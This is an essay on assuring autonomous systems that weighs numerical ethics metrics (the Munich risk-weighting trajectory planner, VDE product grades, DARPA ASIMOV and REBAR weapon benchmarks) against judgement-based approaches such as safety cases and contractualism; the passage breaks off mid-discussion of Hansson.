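# Ethical Judgement and Numerical Metrics in the Assurance of Autonomous Systems

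## Safety cases, ethical claims and metrics

An autonomous system is a machine that makes and carries out decisions in its surroundings without a person directing each one. The driverless car is a familiar example, and Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) also name machines for space exploration, nuclear decommissioning and help in the home in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. Before such a machine goes into service, its makers may have to show a regulator, a customer or the public that its use is acceptable. Engineers call this work assurance, which means giving people justified confidence that a system has some stated property. That property has mostly been safety, and much of the evidence for it is numerical, such as failure rates and test results. But people also want to know whether a system shares its risks fairly and respects the autonomy of those who have to live alongside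 it. People usually support claims of that sort with reasons, and it is not obvious how to combine those reasons with the numbers.

In an ordinary car, engineers are responsible for the brakes and the steering. The driver decides how much room to leave a cyclist, and can be held responsible for leaving too little. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that human decision-makers have historically made such judgements and been the main safeguard against hazards. When there is no driver, developers have to make those judgements in advance for every car in the fleet.

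An ethical judgement can be as small as how much room a vehicle leaves the car beside it. *Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems* discusses an example that Patrick Lin described in 2015, in which an autonomous vehicle between a truck and a small car keeps a little closer to the small car. Its makers could defend this by saying that human drivers do the same, or that it lowers the risk to the vehicle. Either way, they have prioritised the people in the vehicle and the truck over those in the small car. Human drivers do this without thinking or needing anyone's approval, but in a fleet it is a design decision that the developers would have to justify both in their safety argument and on ethical grounds.

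Autonomous systems also weaken two of the usual supports for engineering approval. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) describes a "semantic gap", where the normal conditions for completely specifying what the system should do are absent, and a "responsibility gap", where the normal conditions for holding a human morally responsible for harm are absent. An approver who cannot simply check the system against its specification has to ask whether its behaviour is right. Farrell and colleagues (2026) still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

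### The assurance case

Engineers often set out their reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) repeats a much-cited definition from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, under which the argument has to show that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use in a particular setting. Even a plain safety case therefore contains a value judgement. A test rig can measure how often a brake fails, but somebody has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Porter and colleagues go further and count safety as part of ethics, because avoiding harm is an ethical concern.

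The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. According to Habli and colleagues, regulators were moving away from checking compliance with detailed rules. They would set the goals, and developers and operators, who knew their own systems best, would choose how to meet them and argue that their methods were sufficient. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and Lord Cullen led a public inquiry. The railways adopted safety cases after accidents of their own, and the construction industry did so most recently, for high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. For self-driving cars, the UL 4600 standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address and accounts for the lack of a human operator to step in when something fails.

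There is less evidence that safety cases work than their widespread use would suggest. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible rather than because anyone has shown conclusively that they help. The review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 warned that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork.

In an assurance case, a claim is a statement that someone puts forward for others to accept. Evidence, such as test results, supports the claim, and the argument explains why it does. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, trace this scheme to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who used "warrant" to mean the general way of reasoning from facts to a claim. The context defines what the claim covers, such as the vehicle, the streets and the weather.

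Many authors draw the whole thing as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a British professional network for safety-critical systems, defines the boxes and arrows. For an example, take the imaginary robotaxi service with which Porter and colleagues illustrate PRAISE, their template for ethics assurance cases. The robotaxis carry passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. A fragment of a case about that service might have four boxes:

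- Goal G1, a rectangle: "The service exposes pedestrians to no more than an acceptable risk."
- Context C1: "The operational design domain", that is, the places and conditions for which the engineers designed the system, here the five-mile area together with limits on weather and time of day.
- Goal G2, another rectangle: "Per mile driven, the robotaxis injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do on the same streets."
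- Solution Sn1, a circle: "Injury records from the trial period."

Goals contain claims, and solutions refer to evidence. Solid-headed arrows run from G1 down to G2 and from G2 to Sn1, and each means that the lower box supports the upper one. A hollow-headed arrow joins G1 to its context. If the step from one goal to another needs explaining, the author can describe the reasoning in a parallelogram called a "strategy".

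In this fragment, the step from G2 to G1 needs explaining. G2 compares two rates, while G1 uses the word "acceptable", and the injury records alone cannot justify moving from one to the other. The step also needs the premise that being less dangerous than a human driver is good enough, which pedestrians who may never ride in the vehicle might not accept. GSN only makes the step visible to critics, and the working group states that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

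Even a good case leaves room for doubt, because its support is defeasible. The evidence gives a reason to believe the claim, but later information can remove that reason, which cannot happen with a valid mathematical proof. Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step that joins them a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater starts with "unless": unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

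Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's framework for assurance cases, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), covers both rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. Against G2, it might be hospital records of pedestrian injuries that the operator had missed. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, whether or not the claim is true. For example, the trial might have taken place at night, when hardly anyone was out walking. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under the framework's rules, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it, until the team resolves the defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt.

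Ethical claims can fail in the same way. Suppose that G2 is true and pedestrian injuries fall overall, but injuries to wheelchair users rise. The injury rate is still correct, but it no longer justifies the conclusion "acceptable".

### What "quantitative" can mean

Someone who calls an assurance case quantitative may mean that it contains a measured property of the system, sets a numerical threshold for accepting the system, or puts a number on confidence in the argument. These meanings are easy to confuse. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) distinguishes them by listing the system's performance, the criteria for accepting that performance, and the associated confidence among the things a case should communicate.

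Suppose the robotaxis have driven three million miles without injuring a pedestrian, and the city council has set its threshold at one injury per million miles. The measured property, injuries per million miles, is zero, so the service seems to pass. A service that had driven only 300,000 miles without an injury would have the same measured rate, but few people would trust the two results equally.

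The two records have the same measured rate and are compared with the same threshold, but they justify different levels of confidence. If injuries happen independently at a constant true rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of seeing none in *n* million miles is e^(−*rn*). If the true rate is exactly at the council's threshold (*r* = 1), the chance of three million miles without an injury is e^(−3), about 5%, and the chance of 300,000 miles without one is e^(−0.3), about 74%. So the longer record is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below the threshold, while the shorter one is hardly any evidence.

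That calculation covers only chance variation in the sample, not whether the trial streets resembled those of the real service or whether the operator recorded every injury. Some engineers want a number that covers these doubts too. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues, the "Baconian probability", which despite its name is a pair of counts: a case with ten listed defeaters, eight of them resolved, scores 8|10. Other engineers describe confidence in words. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the calculation of confidence very much a research topic and allows that the result might simply be "adequate", so a case can contain many measurements but no number for confidence.

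Whether a claim is qualitative or quantitative does not determine whether it is subjective or objective. A qualitative claim is one whose content is not a number, and outsiders can often check it. For example, they can check whether the passenger can stop the robotaxi by pressing a button, or whether the operator consulted disability groups before the launch. A number, meanwhile, may be based on opinion. One of the ways of scoring confidence in Assurance 2.0 uses subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something. The Baconian count seems more objective, but somebody had to decide which doubts to list and which of them to call resolved. The council also had to choose its threshold, because no measurement could have supplied it. Whether the service meets that threshold is a question of fact, but further measurement of the robotaxis will not settle whether the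 council chose well.

### The York workshop and its three strategies

At a York workshop on 22 January 2021, 19 discussants from engineering, ethics and regulatory policy considered the problem of combining ethics and engineering. The workshop report describes ethics as largely qualitative and engineering as inherently quantitative. It also warns that the remarks it records may not be firm positions, so it works better as a list of options than as a survey of expert opinion.

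Engineers do not rely only on numerical claims to argue that a system is safe. Bishop and colleagues divide the arguments in safety cases into deterministic, probabilistic and qualitative ones, and only probabilistic arguments aim at a numerical level. A deterministic argument, such as a formal proof that software meets its specification, concludes that a claim is true or false. A qualitative argument appeals to evidence such as compliance with quality standards or the skills of the staff. Engineers use all three, but other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues rank deterministic arguments first and qualitative ones last, which partly explains why engineers can be unreceptive to an ethical claim without a number. Ethical questions can also involve numbers. Anyone who asks whether the robotaxis distribute risk fairly will eventually want to know how much risk different people face.

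The workshop recorded three strategies: reduce all ethical considerations to numbers, reduce only some of them, or run ethical and engineering assessments in parallel. Each can be developed into a fuller view of how autonomous systems should be approved.

To reduce every ethical requirement to numbers, the developer of the robotaxi service would first turn "the risks are fairly shared" into a metric, a rule that assigns a number to some feature of the system or its effects. One candidate is the ratio between the injury rates in the city's poorest and richest districts. The developer would then agree a threshold, do the same for autonomy and every other ethical requirement, and test the service against all the thresholds. The general form of this view is that ethical requirements should be numerical so that engineers can design for them and check them like any other requirement.

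With parallel processes, the engineers would assess the injury figures while a separate group deliberated about fairness, and neither would have to translate its findings into the other's terms. This strategy alone does not determine what happens if the engineers are satisfied and the other group is not. Defenders of the view that develops it answer that ethical acceptability is a matter for judgement, which the figures may inform but cannot replace. They also worry about how figures affect deliberation. Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at York, has expressed this worry by remarking that numbers drive out argument.

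The remaining strategy expresses some considerations as numbers and leaves others in words, which raises the problem of how to combine the two. Injury rates by district are easy to measure, but no one can measure in the same way whether a pedestrian who never agreed to share the street with robotaxis has a fair complaint. Under this strategy, both should go in a single assurance case, with metrics supporting the claims they can and reasons supporting the rest, so that a critic can challenge the steps between them.

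## The case for expressing ethical requirements as numbers

A robotaxi that overtakes a cyclist puts the cyclist at some risk so that its passenger arrives sooner. The software that chose this path trades the cyclist's safety against the passenger's time at some rate, even if its makers never discussed one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) observes that planning a vehicle's motion distributes risk among road users at least implicitly. The best argument for putting ethical requirements into numbers is probably that the software will contain the trade-off anyway, so its makers should write it down where other people can inspect it.

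Developers can test an ethical requirement that is expressed as a number. Suppose a council licenses an autonomous car service and caps the ratio of injury rates between the poorest and richest districts at 1.2. The developer can simulate each new software release and check the ratio before any car uses it. If one release scores 1.1 and the next scores 1.4, the service has become less fair by this measure, even if the cars now arrive sooner. An auditor with the injury records can recalculate the ratio without having to trust the company. The council can also suspend the operator's licence when the ratio passes 1.2, whereas it would struggle to show in court that the operator had broken a promise to "share risks fairly".

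Expressing ethical requirements as numbers also makes conflicts between them harder to hide. A company can promise in its ethics policy to minimise harm, treat everyone equally and protect the vulnerable, and readers may not notice that these promises sometimes conflict. The conflict becomes clear to a programmer who has to combine them in one formula and specify how much of one to give up for another.

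Engineers have tried to do this for cars, for AI products in general and for weapons.

### A planner that weighs risks

At the Technical University of Munich, Geisslinger and colleagues built a planner that chooses a car's path (a journal version of their paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023). At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each would create for every nearby road user. It then selects the path with the lowest value on its cost function, and the car follows that path for one step before the planner repeats the process.

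Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts where each road user will go, with a bell curve of less likely positions around each prediction. From these predictions, the planner calculates the probability that its own car will hit them. The risk to a person varies along the path, and the planner uses the highest value.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends largely on how much a collision changes a person's speed. That change equals the relative speed of the two parties multiplied by the other party's share of their combined mass. Suppose a car of 1,500 kg hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by less than 0.6. The planner converts the change in speed, Δ*v*, into harm with the formula

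*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

where *c*_area depends on the area of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, so that *H* tracks the probability of a serious injury, and they fitted people in vehicles separately from pedestrians and cyclists. Even this part of the work involved ethical decisions. They left out age, gender and damage to property, and they declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

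The planner then has a risk estimate for every person on every path, and it has to compare the paths. Its cost function uses four quantities:

- Overall risk is the average of everyone's risk.
- Inequality is the average difference in risk between any two people.
- Worst harm is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off.
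- Responsibility is a deduction for the risk to people who create the danger themselves, for example by breaking traffic rules. Cars and trucks always receive a small deduction because of the danger that their mass brings to the road. The planner never deducts a person's whole risk, since it would then ignore that person's safety.

The cost of a path's risks is a weighted sum:

*w*_B × (overall risk − responsibility) + *w*_E × inequality + *w*_M × worst harm

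In ordinary driving, the planner also penalises discomfort and lost time. It applies a fifth principle as well, a maximum acceptable risk. The car may take a path above this maximum only when it has no other option. For example, if overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the maximum, the car stays behind them.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from recordings of real traffic and others handmade to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weight, except for responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users could not react to the car. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that did not consider risk.

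They then compared the 100 highest risks that each planner created for each group. The ethical planner's own car faced about as much risk as the selfish planner's car, while other road users, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. If that result holds on real streets, a fairer planner would add very little risk for its passengers. But the ethical planner was minimising a function of these same risk estimates, so it had an advantage in this comparison. In the simulated crashes, which are a more independent check, the total harm to other road users was similar for both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of crashes.

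TUM (2023) announced in a press release that it would test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. Until then, it had validated the software only in simulation. Later work has mostly extended the approach rather than settled its ethical questions. For example, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the Munich model with better predictions of where other road users will go. These make the risk estimates more accurate, but they don't determine what the weights should be.

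### Three manoeuvres

Suppose the predictions are perfect. A robotaxi can make one of three manoeuvres, each of which would put a different amount of risk on its passenger, a pedestrian and a cyclist. The numbers are invented, in some common unit of risk.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Total | Average difference | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
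| B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1.3 | 3 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks B, one that divides risk as equally as possible picks A, and one that minimises the highest individual risk picks C.

A is an odd choice, because it is worse than C for all three people. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, since choosing only on the basis of equal shares can leave everyone worse off. The developers could require the planner to first discard any manoeuvre that is worse for everyone than some alternative. That would eliminate A, but it wouldn't help with the choice between B and C, because the passenger and the pedestrian do better under B and the cyclist does better under C.

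The Munich planner uses weights to combine principles and choose between the manoeuvres. If we apply its formula to the table, leaving out responsibility and using the highest risk in place of the worst harm, the planner picks C when the weights are equal. It picks B if overall risk gets more than three-quarters of the total weight. It picks A, which is worse than C for everyone, if inequality gets 60% of the weight and the other two principles get 20% each.

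Each of these answers is exact, and anyone who repeats the arithmetic will get the same one. But somebody must first choose a principle or a set of weights, and the table doesn't determine that choice. The arithmetic also depends on the assumption that a single scale can measure everything that matters, which people who think some values are incommensurable would deny.

Equal weights don't necessarily make the Munich planner neutral between ethical principles, because the effect of a weight depends on the size of the quantity it multiplies. A collision with a probability of one in a thousand and a harm of 0.5 has a risk of 0.0005. The worst-harm term ignores the probability, so with the exponent γ set to 1 it would be 0.5, a thousand times larger, and would dominate the other terms. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced γ to correct for this, and in this case it would have to be about 11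 to make the two numbers equal. So γ acts as another weight, and someone told only that all the principles "count equally" doesn't know how the car will behave.

### Grades for products

The Munich planner needs numbers to choose a path, whereas a buyer or regulator needs to compare whole products. The German electrical engineering association VDE has designed a grading scheme for that purpose, modelled on the energy labels on household appliances, with grades from A to G for categories such as transparency and fairness (VDE, 2022). In his 2023 slides, project leader Sebastian Hallensleben described the aim as making ethics measurable and enforceable. He contrasted the grades with explicit ethical rules, such as a rule that a child matters more than an old person.

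*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out VDE SPEC 90012, a scheme based on values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). The five values are transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each value has several criteria, and each criterion has indicators, which are mostly questions about the product. The observables are the possible answers, and each answer has a grade.

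One criterion under fairness is "assuring fairness during development", and one of its indicators is whether the developer has metrics to track fairness. A developer with no metric gets a G, and one with a single metric gets an E. For a C, the developer needs several metrics that fit its stated definition of fairness throughout the product's life. For a B, it must also have developed them with the people concerned, including marginalised groups, and for an A, it must publish them as well.

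To combine the grades, an assessor converts A to 0, B to 1 and so on up to 6 for G, then averages the numbers and rounds the result. But a G on a "negative anchor" indicator lowers the whole criterion to G, and an A on a "positive anchor" raises it to A. The assessor then averages the criteria, weighted equally, to get a grade for each value. VDE sets no minimum grade, but a city could require at least a B for fairness from anyone who wants to run robotaxis.

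That would give the city something it could check and enforce, but the grade might not mean what residents expect. The value "fairness" has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological impact, which includes whether the developer's data centres run on renewable energy. A robotaxi company that did nothing about fairness during development would get a G for that criterion, but with excellent suppliers and green electricity it could get an A for each of the other two. The average would be (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, which is a C for fairness. The grade for having metrics would not fall if the city's streets became more dangerous for wheelchair users, because that indicator covers only whether the metrics exist and how the developer chose them, not their results.

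The scheme is still useful. If a product received a G for fairness during development, an inspector could find that G one level down. The indicators also reward developers for consulting the people affected, which they might not do otherwise. But weighting the criteria equally is a value judgement, just as it was for the planner. The scheme also combines grades in two different ways. It averages grades across criteria, but for a product with several parts, such as several datasets, it takes the lowest grade that any part receives. Averaging resembles minimising the total in the three-manoeuvre example, and taking the lowest grade resembles protecting the worst-off.

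Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge that the approach requires such judgements. They quote the earlier AI Ethics Impact Group report that introduced the approach and warned that nobody can deduce the criteria from the values, or the indicators from the criteria. People have to make new normative decisions at every level.

### Benchmarks for weapons

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has gone furthest in trying to express ethics as numbers. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked for ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act ethically in it. DARPA complained that discussion of the ethics of autonomy had been qualitative since Isaac Asimov's stories of 1942. It wanted something more like Technology Readiness Levels, the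 scale engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature a technology is. Proposers had to break down the department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into things a test could observe.

DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each and set targets for the benchmarks themselves. "Coverage" is the share of test situations that a benchmark can score, and its target was 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. "Repeatability" had targets of 68% and then 95%. DARPA defines it as how often a benchmark returns the correct level, but its worked example counts how many of 50 nearly identical situations receive the same score. A benchmark that always gave the same wrong score would do very well by that count. A third target, "compactness", concerned how few inputs a benchmark needed, and DARPA left its value open. It also left the weighting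 of the different measures to the proposers, who were to discuss it "as appropriate".

In December, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts and said it was not focusing on qualitative benchmarks. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said nobody knew whether the goal was possible. DARPA promised that the work would be public and said it intended the resulting tools to be open to everyone.

Researchers at Kitware, one of the seven contractors, worked with several other organisations on a benchmark that uses the same five principles and measures "Autonomy Readiness Levels", as DARPA had proposed. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks the principles down into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. The researchers tried the benchmark on a simulated drone that had to find and report military targets, such as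 a mobile radar.

The benchmark gives each observable an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100. In an example for detecting vehicles, the time of day, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude are each rated, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty. A drone that spots a vehicle from 6,000 metres, eight hours from solar noon but in clear weather, scores only 10, because the lack of rain and fog is rated 10.

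Rain and fog make a vehicle harder to see, and misidentifying it could kill people who should not have been targets. But fog may not make a situation *ethically* harder. DARPA had said it wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations rather than how well they recognise objects. Diller and colleagues can also vary other conditions, such as the number of bystanders, which seems closer to what DARPA had in mind.

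Diller and colleagues combine the scores in a way that can raise a drone's score when it fails an observable. A behaviour's score is the lowest difficulty among the observables that the drone passed, and the same rule applies further up the tree. In their example, three observables have difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. A drone that passes all three scores 30. If it fails the easiest one, the benchmark excludes that observable and the score rises to 50.

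Diller and colleagues report a second number alongside the score, the proportion of observables that the drone passed, which falls from 100% to about 67%. They call this number "confidence", although it is only a pass rate. The two runs together give a score of 40 and a pass rate of about 83%, whereas a drone that had passed everything in both runs would have had a score of 30 and a pass rate of 100%. They chose the rule to track successes and failures separately, and someone who reads both numbers will see that something went wrong. But the benchmark does not specify how an official should weigh a higher score against missed observables when deciding which drone is readier.

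The University of New South Wales, another of the seven contractors, holds its contract with Arizona State University (UNSW, 2025). Three UNSW researchers, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), address the problem of weights in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*. They consider a commander who uses a computer to simulate so many scenarios that no human could judge the ethics of every choice in each one. They propose that people design the ethical measures beforehand and choose among the final options afterwards, while the computer works out the weights in between.

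The method sets each measure's weight by how much that measure varies across the simulated results. A measure that hardly varies carries little information, so it gets little weight. Akay and colleagues give the example of casualties that stay high in every scenario and should therefore count for less. This makes some sense, because a quantity that is the same for every option cannot help anyone choose between them. But if every option kills many people, the commander should probably ask whether to carry out any of them, and a low weight on casualties makes that question easier to miss. Akay and colleagues accept that variation is not the same as moral importance. They assume that the commander has already built each measure's importance into its scale, so the value judgement is made in setting the scales rather than the weights.

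One of their formulas also conflicts with their own reasoning. They hold that a measure should not get a high weight if it varies by a similar amount under every course of action. Yet the formula makes the weight proportional to entropy, which here is greatest when the variances are equal. Suppose there are two courses of action and two measures. The first measure has the same variance under both courses of action, and the second has nine times as much variance under one as under the other. The formula gives the first measure about 68% of the weight, when by their argument it should get the smaller share. Being able to find this mistake with a few lines of arithmetic is a point in favour of writing formulas down, since a reader could not have done so if a committee had described its weighting in prose.

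### Letting the public set the weights

Someone who favours numbers can accept all of this and reply that engineers were never supposed to choose the weights. The public could choose them through a survey, or a legislature could write them into law. Geisslinger and colleagues take roughly this view. They want the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to come from a consensus among all road users, and they planned user studies as the next step.

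In the three-manoeuvre example, a survey might work quite well. Suppose a third of the respondents care only about the total, a third only about equality and a third only about the highest risk. Averaging their weights gives the three criteria equal weight, and the planner picks C. C would also win a majority vote against either A or B. So people who disagree about principles can still agree about what a car should do.

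But suppose the three people on the road each vote in their own interest. The passenger and the pedestrian face no risk under B, so they vote for it, and the cyclist, who bears all the risk, is outvoted two to one. Survey organisers therefore have to decide whose preferences count and whether a majority may impose a risk on a minority. They can ask people to answer as if they did not know which of the three they would be, but then they have already taken a position on what fairness requires.

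Geisslinger and colleagues also say it is important that users can choose the settings, which seems harder to reconcile with their aims. They cite research showing that passengers have an incentive to ride in vehicles that protect them regardless of the harm to others. If each passenger sets the weights, many may choose something close to the selfish planner, and the cyclists outside will have no say in that choice.

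VDE developed its scheme through a more formal process, but the process was not open to everybody. The project group included people from BASF, Siemens, SAP and several universities, and VDE's procedure does not require all potential stakeholders to take part. A city that adopted the scheme would also adopt this group's decision to count each criterion equally.

A survey's results can also go out of date. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethical preferences differ between people, conflict with one another and change with the situation, so no single setting will stay right for the life of a system. Its example is a drone that monitors the environment. How much the drone may disturb wildlife can depend on the season, and how closely it may film can depend on how the people nearby feel about it. The paper proposes that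 systems negotiate between preferences while they operate. Negotiation would keep the weights up to date, but somebody would still have to decide who takes part and what to do when it fails.

Law has more authority than a survey, and it already makes some of these trade-offs. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a speed limit balances risk against the flow of traffic. A legal maximum for risk could work similarly, and developers would at least know what they had to meet. However, Autili and colleagues think regulation can settle only some of the ethical choices. Drawing on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, they distinguish "hard ethics", the limits that law and safety rules impose, from "soft ethics", the choices that remain within those limits. If B and C are both legal, the developer still has to choose between them.

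A legislature could go further and set the weights itself. This would be better than leaving them to a company, because the public could see the weights and vote out the people who set them. The car would then pick B or C according to law, and an inspector could confirm that it had done so. But if the law led the car to pick B, the cyclist could reasonably ask why the other two people should face no risk. The legislature would have to explain why it chose those weights, not just quote them, since they are what the cyclist objects to.

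## The case for leaving ethical acceptability to judgement

People who think ethical acceptability is a matter for judgement start from complaints like the cyclist's about manoeuvre B. The law may have favoured B for its low total risk, but she can answer that no single person on the road bears that total. These people argue that the merit of her complaint depends on reasons that somebody has to weigh.

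### Objections that don't add up

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built his theory of right and wrong, contractualism, around complaints of this kind. In this theory, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and that an objection fails if every alternative would put a greater burden on somebody else. PRAISE, the template for ethics assurance cases, relies on the same idea.

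In the three-manoeuvre example, the cyclist can reasonably reject B, because it gives her a risk of 5 when C would give nobody more than 3. The pedestrian might object to C because he would face no risk under B, but he can't reasonably maintain that objection when his burden under C is 3 and the cyclist's under B is 5. The passenger would also prefer B, but the passenger and pedestrian can't combine their objections to C to outweigh the cyclist's objection to B.

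This refusal to add up benefits across people matters most when one side has very many people. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. If we add up the benefits, enough headaches will outweigh Ann's life. A contractualist compares her death with each person's headache separately, and so saves her however many headaches there are.

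An engineer could reply that a car can apply Scanlon's principle as easily as it can minimise total risk. The planner that minimised the highest individual risk also picked C. So far, the argument only counts against adding people's risks together, and we still have to measure each person's risk to compare them.

That reply works as long as risk is the only thing people can object to. But a rule that assigns burdens by race can impose the same burden as a rule that assigns them at random, and the person who bears it has an extra reason to reject the racist rule. Suppose two planners each give the cyclist a risk of 3, one because the road is narrow and the other because the company has noticed that cyclists sue less often than passengers. She has a much stronger objection to the second planner, even though her risk is the same. The engineers could add a penalty for bad reasons to the cost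 function, but they would first have to judge how bad each reason was.

### When the number of people seems to matter

Contractualists have trouble with some cases in which most people would want to count the lives at stake. In an example from John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has the same objection to drowning, so it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Many contractualists try to avoid that result by arguing that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and that a lifeguard who still tossed a coin would be treating the other four as if they weren't there.

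This answer is less helpful when the burdens are unequal. Derek Parfit's discussion suggests a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people each suffering it for a hundred years minus a day. The lone sufferer has the strongest individual complaint, but it is hard to believe that we should spare her and let the million suffer. A contractualist can accept that we should, or can say that the complaints are close enough to count as equal and break the tie by the number of people affected. On the second option, a city that had to choose between one severe injury and fifty slightly milder ones would need to know how many injuries each choice involved.

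Risk causes a bigger problem, which affects every car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life until a careful driver kills him in an accident. If we judge by how things turned out (*ex post*), Bob's objection to allowing cars is stronger than anyone's objection to banning them, because death is worse than inconvenience. Someone in any large city will die this way, so no large city could allow cars. Most contractualists, now including Scanlon, therefore give at least some weight to how things looked beforehand (*ex ante*), when Bob had a tiny chance of dying and could expect large benefits.

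Rüger explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Each child's expected value is 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Frick would choose the second, since it is the better bet for every child. Someone who judges *ex post* would choose the first, because the second is almost certain to leave some child dead, and that child's complaint would be stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg.

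Rüger finds Frick's reasoning seductive but argues that it reintroduces adding up across people. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him either kill the hostage in the weakest box or injure the other 25, each of whom would fall from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, a contractualist will tell you to protect her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage's expected value is then about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and about 9.52 if he injures the rest, so Frick's method permits the killing. When everyone faces the same odds, each person's expected value equals the group's average, and the option with the best average also has the best total.

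A robotaxi's developers are usually looking at opaque boxes, because they don't know whom their cars will hit. If everybody spent equal time as a passenger, a pedestrian and a cyclist, their average risk would be about 1.7 under B and 2.3 under C, so everyone would have reason to prefer B. But someone who always cycles faces 5 under B and 3 under C. She is in a similar position to Jeb, an Amish farmer in the encyclopedia's article who lives under a flight path, gains nothing from air travel and dies when debris falls on him. A contractualist could tell Jeb that he benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own ways of life, even when this puts others at small risk. The developers could tell the cyclist the same thing. Data on who cycles and who rides would show how uneven the risks are, but somebody would still have to judge whether the developers' answer is good enough.

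Two policies with the same figures can also deserve different verdicts. Frances Kamm asks whether a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. She then asks whether the city may forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them when the delay would kill five patients on board. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, although in both cases one pedestrian dies for every five patients saved. *Ex ante* reasoning can also leave out what happens after a crash. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. A company that could justify its service to everyone beforehand would still seem to owe compensation to a pedestrian it injured.

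### One person's risk and another's benefit

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes a similar complaint without relying on Scanlon's theory. In standard risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson objects that this allows a benefit to one person to offset a risk to another.

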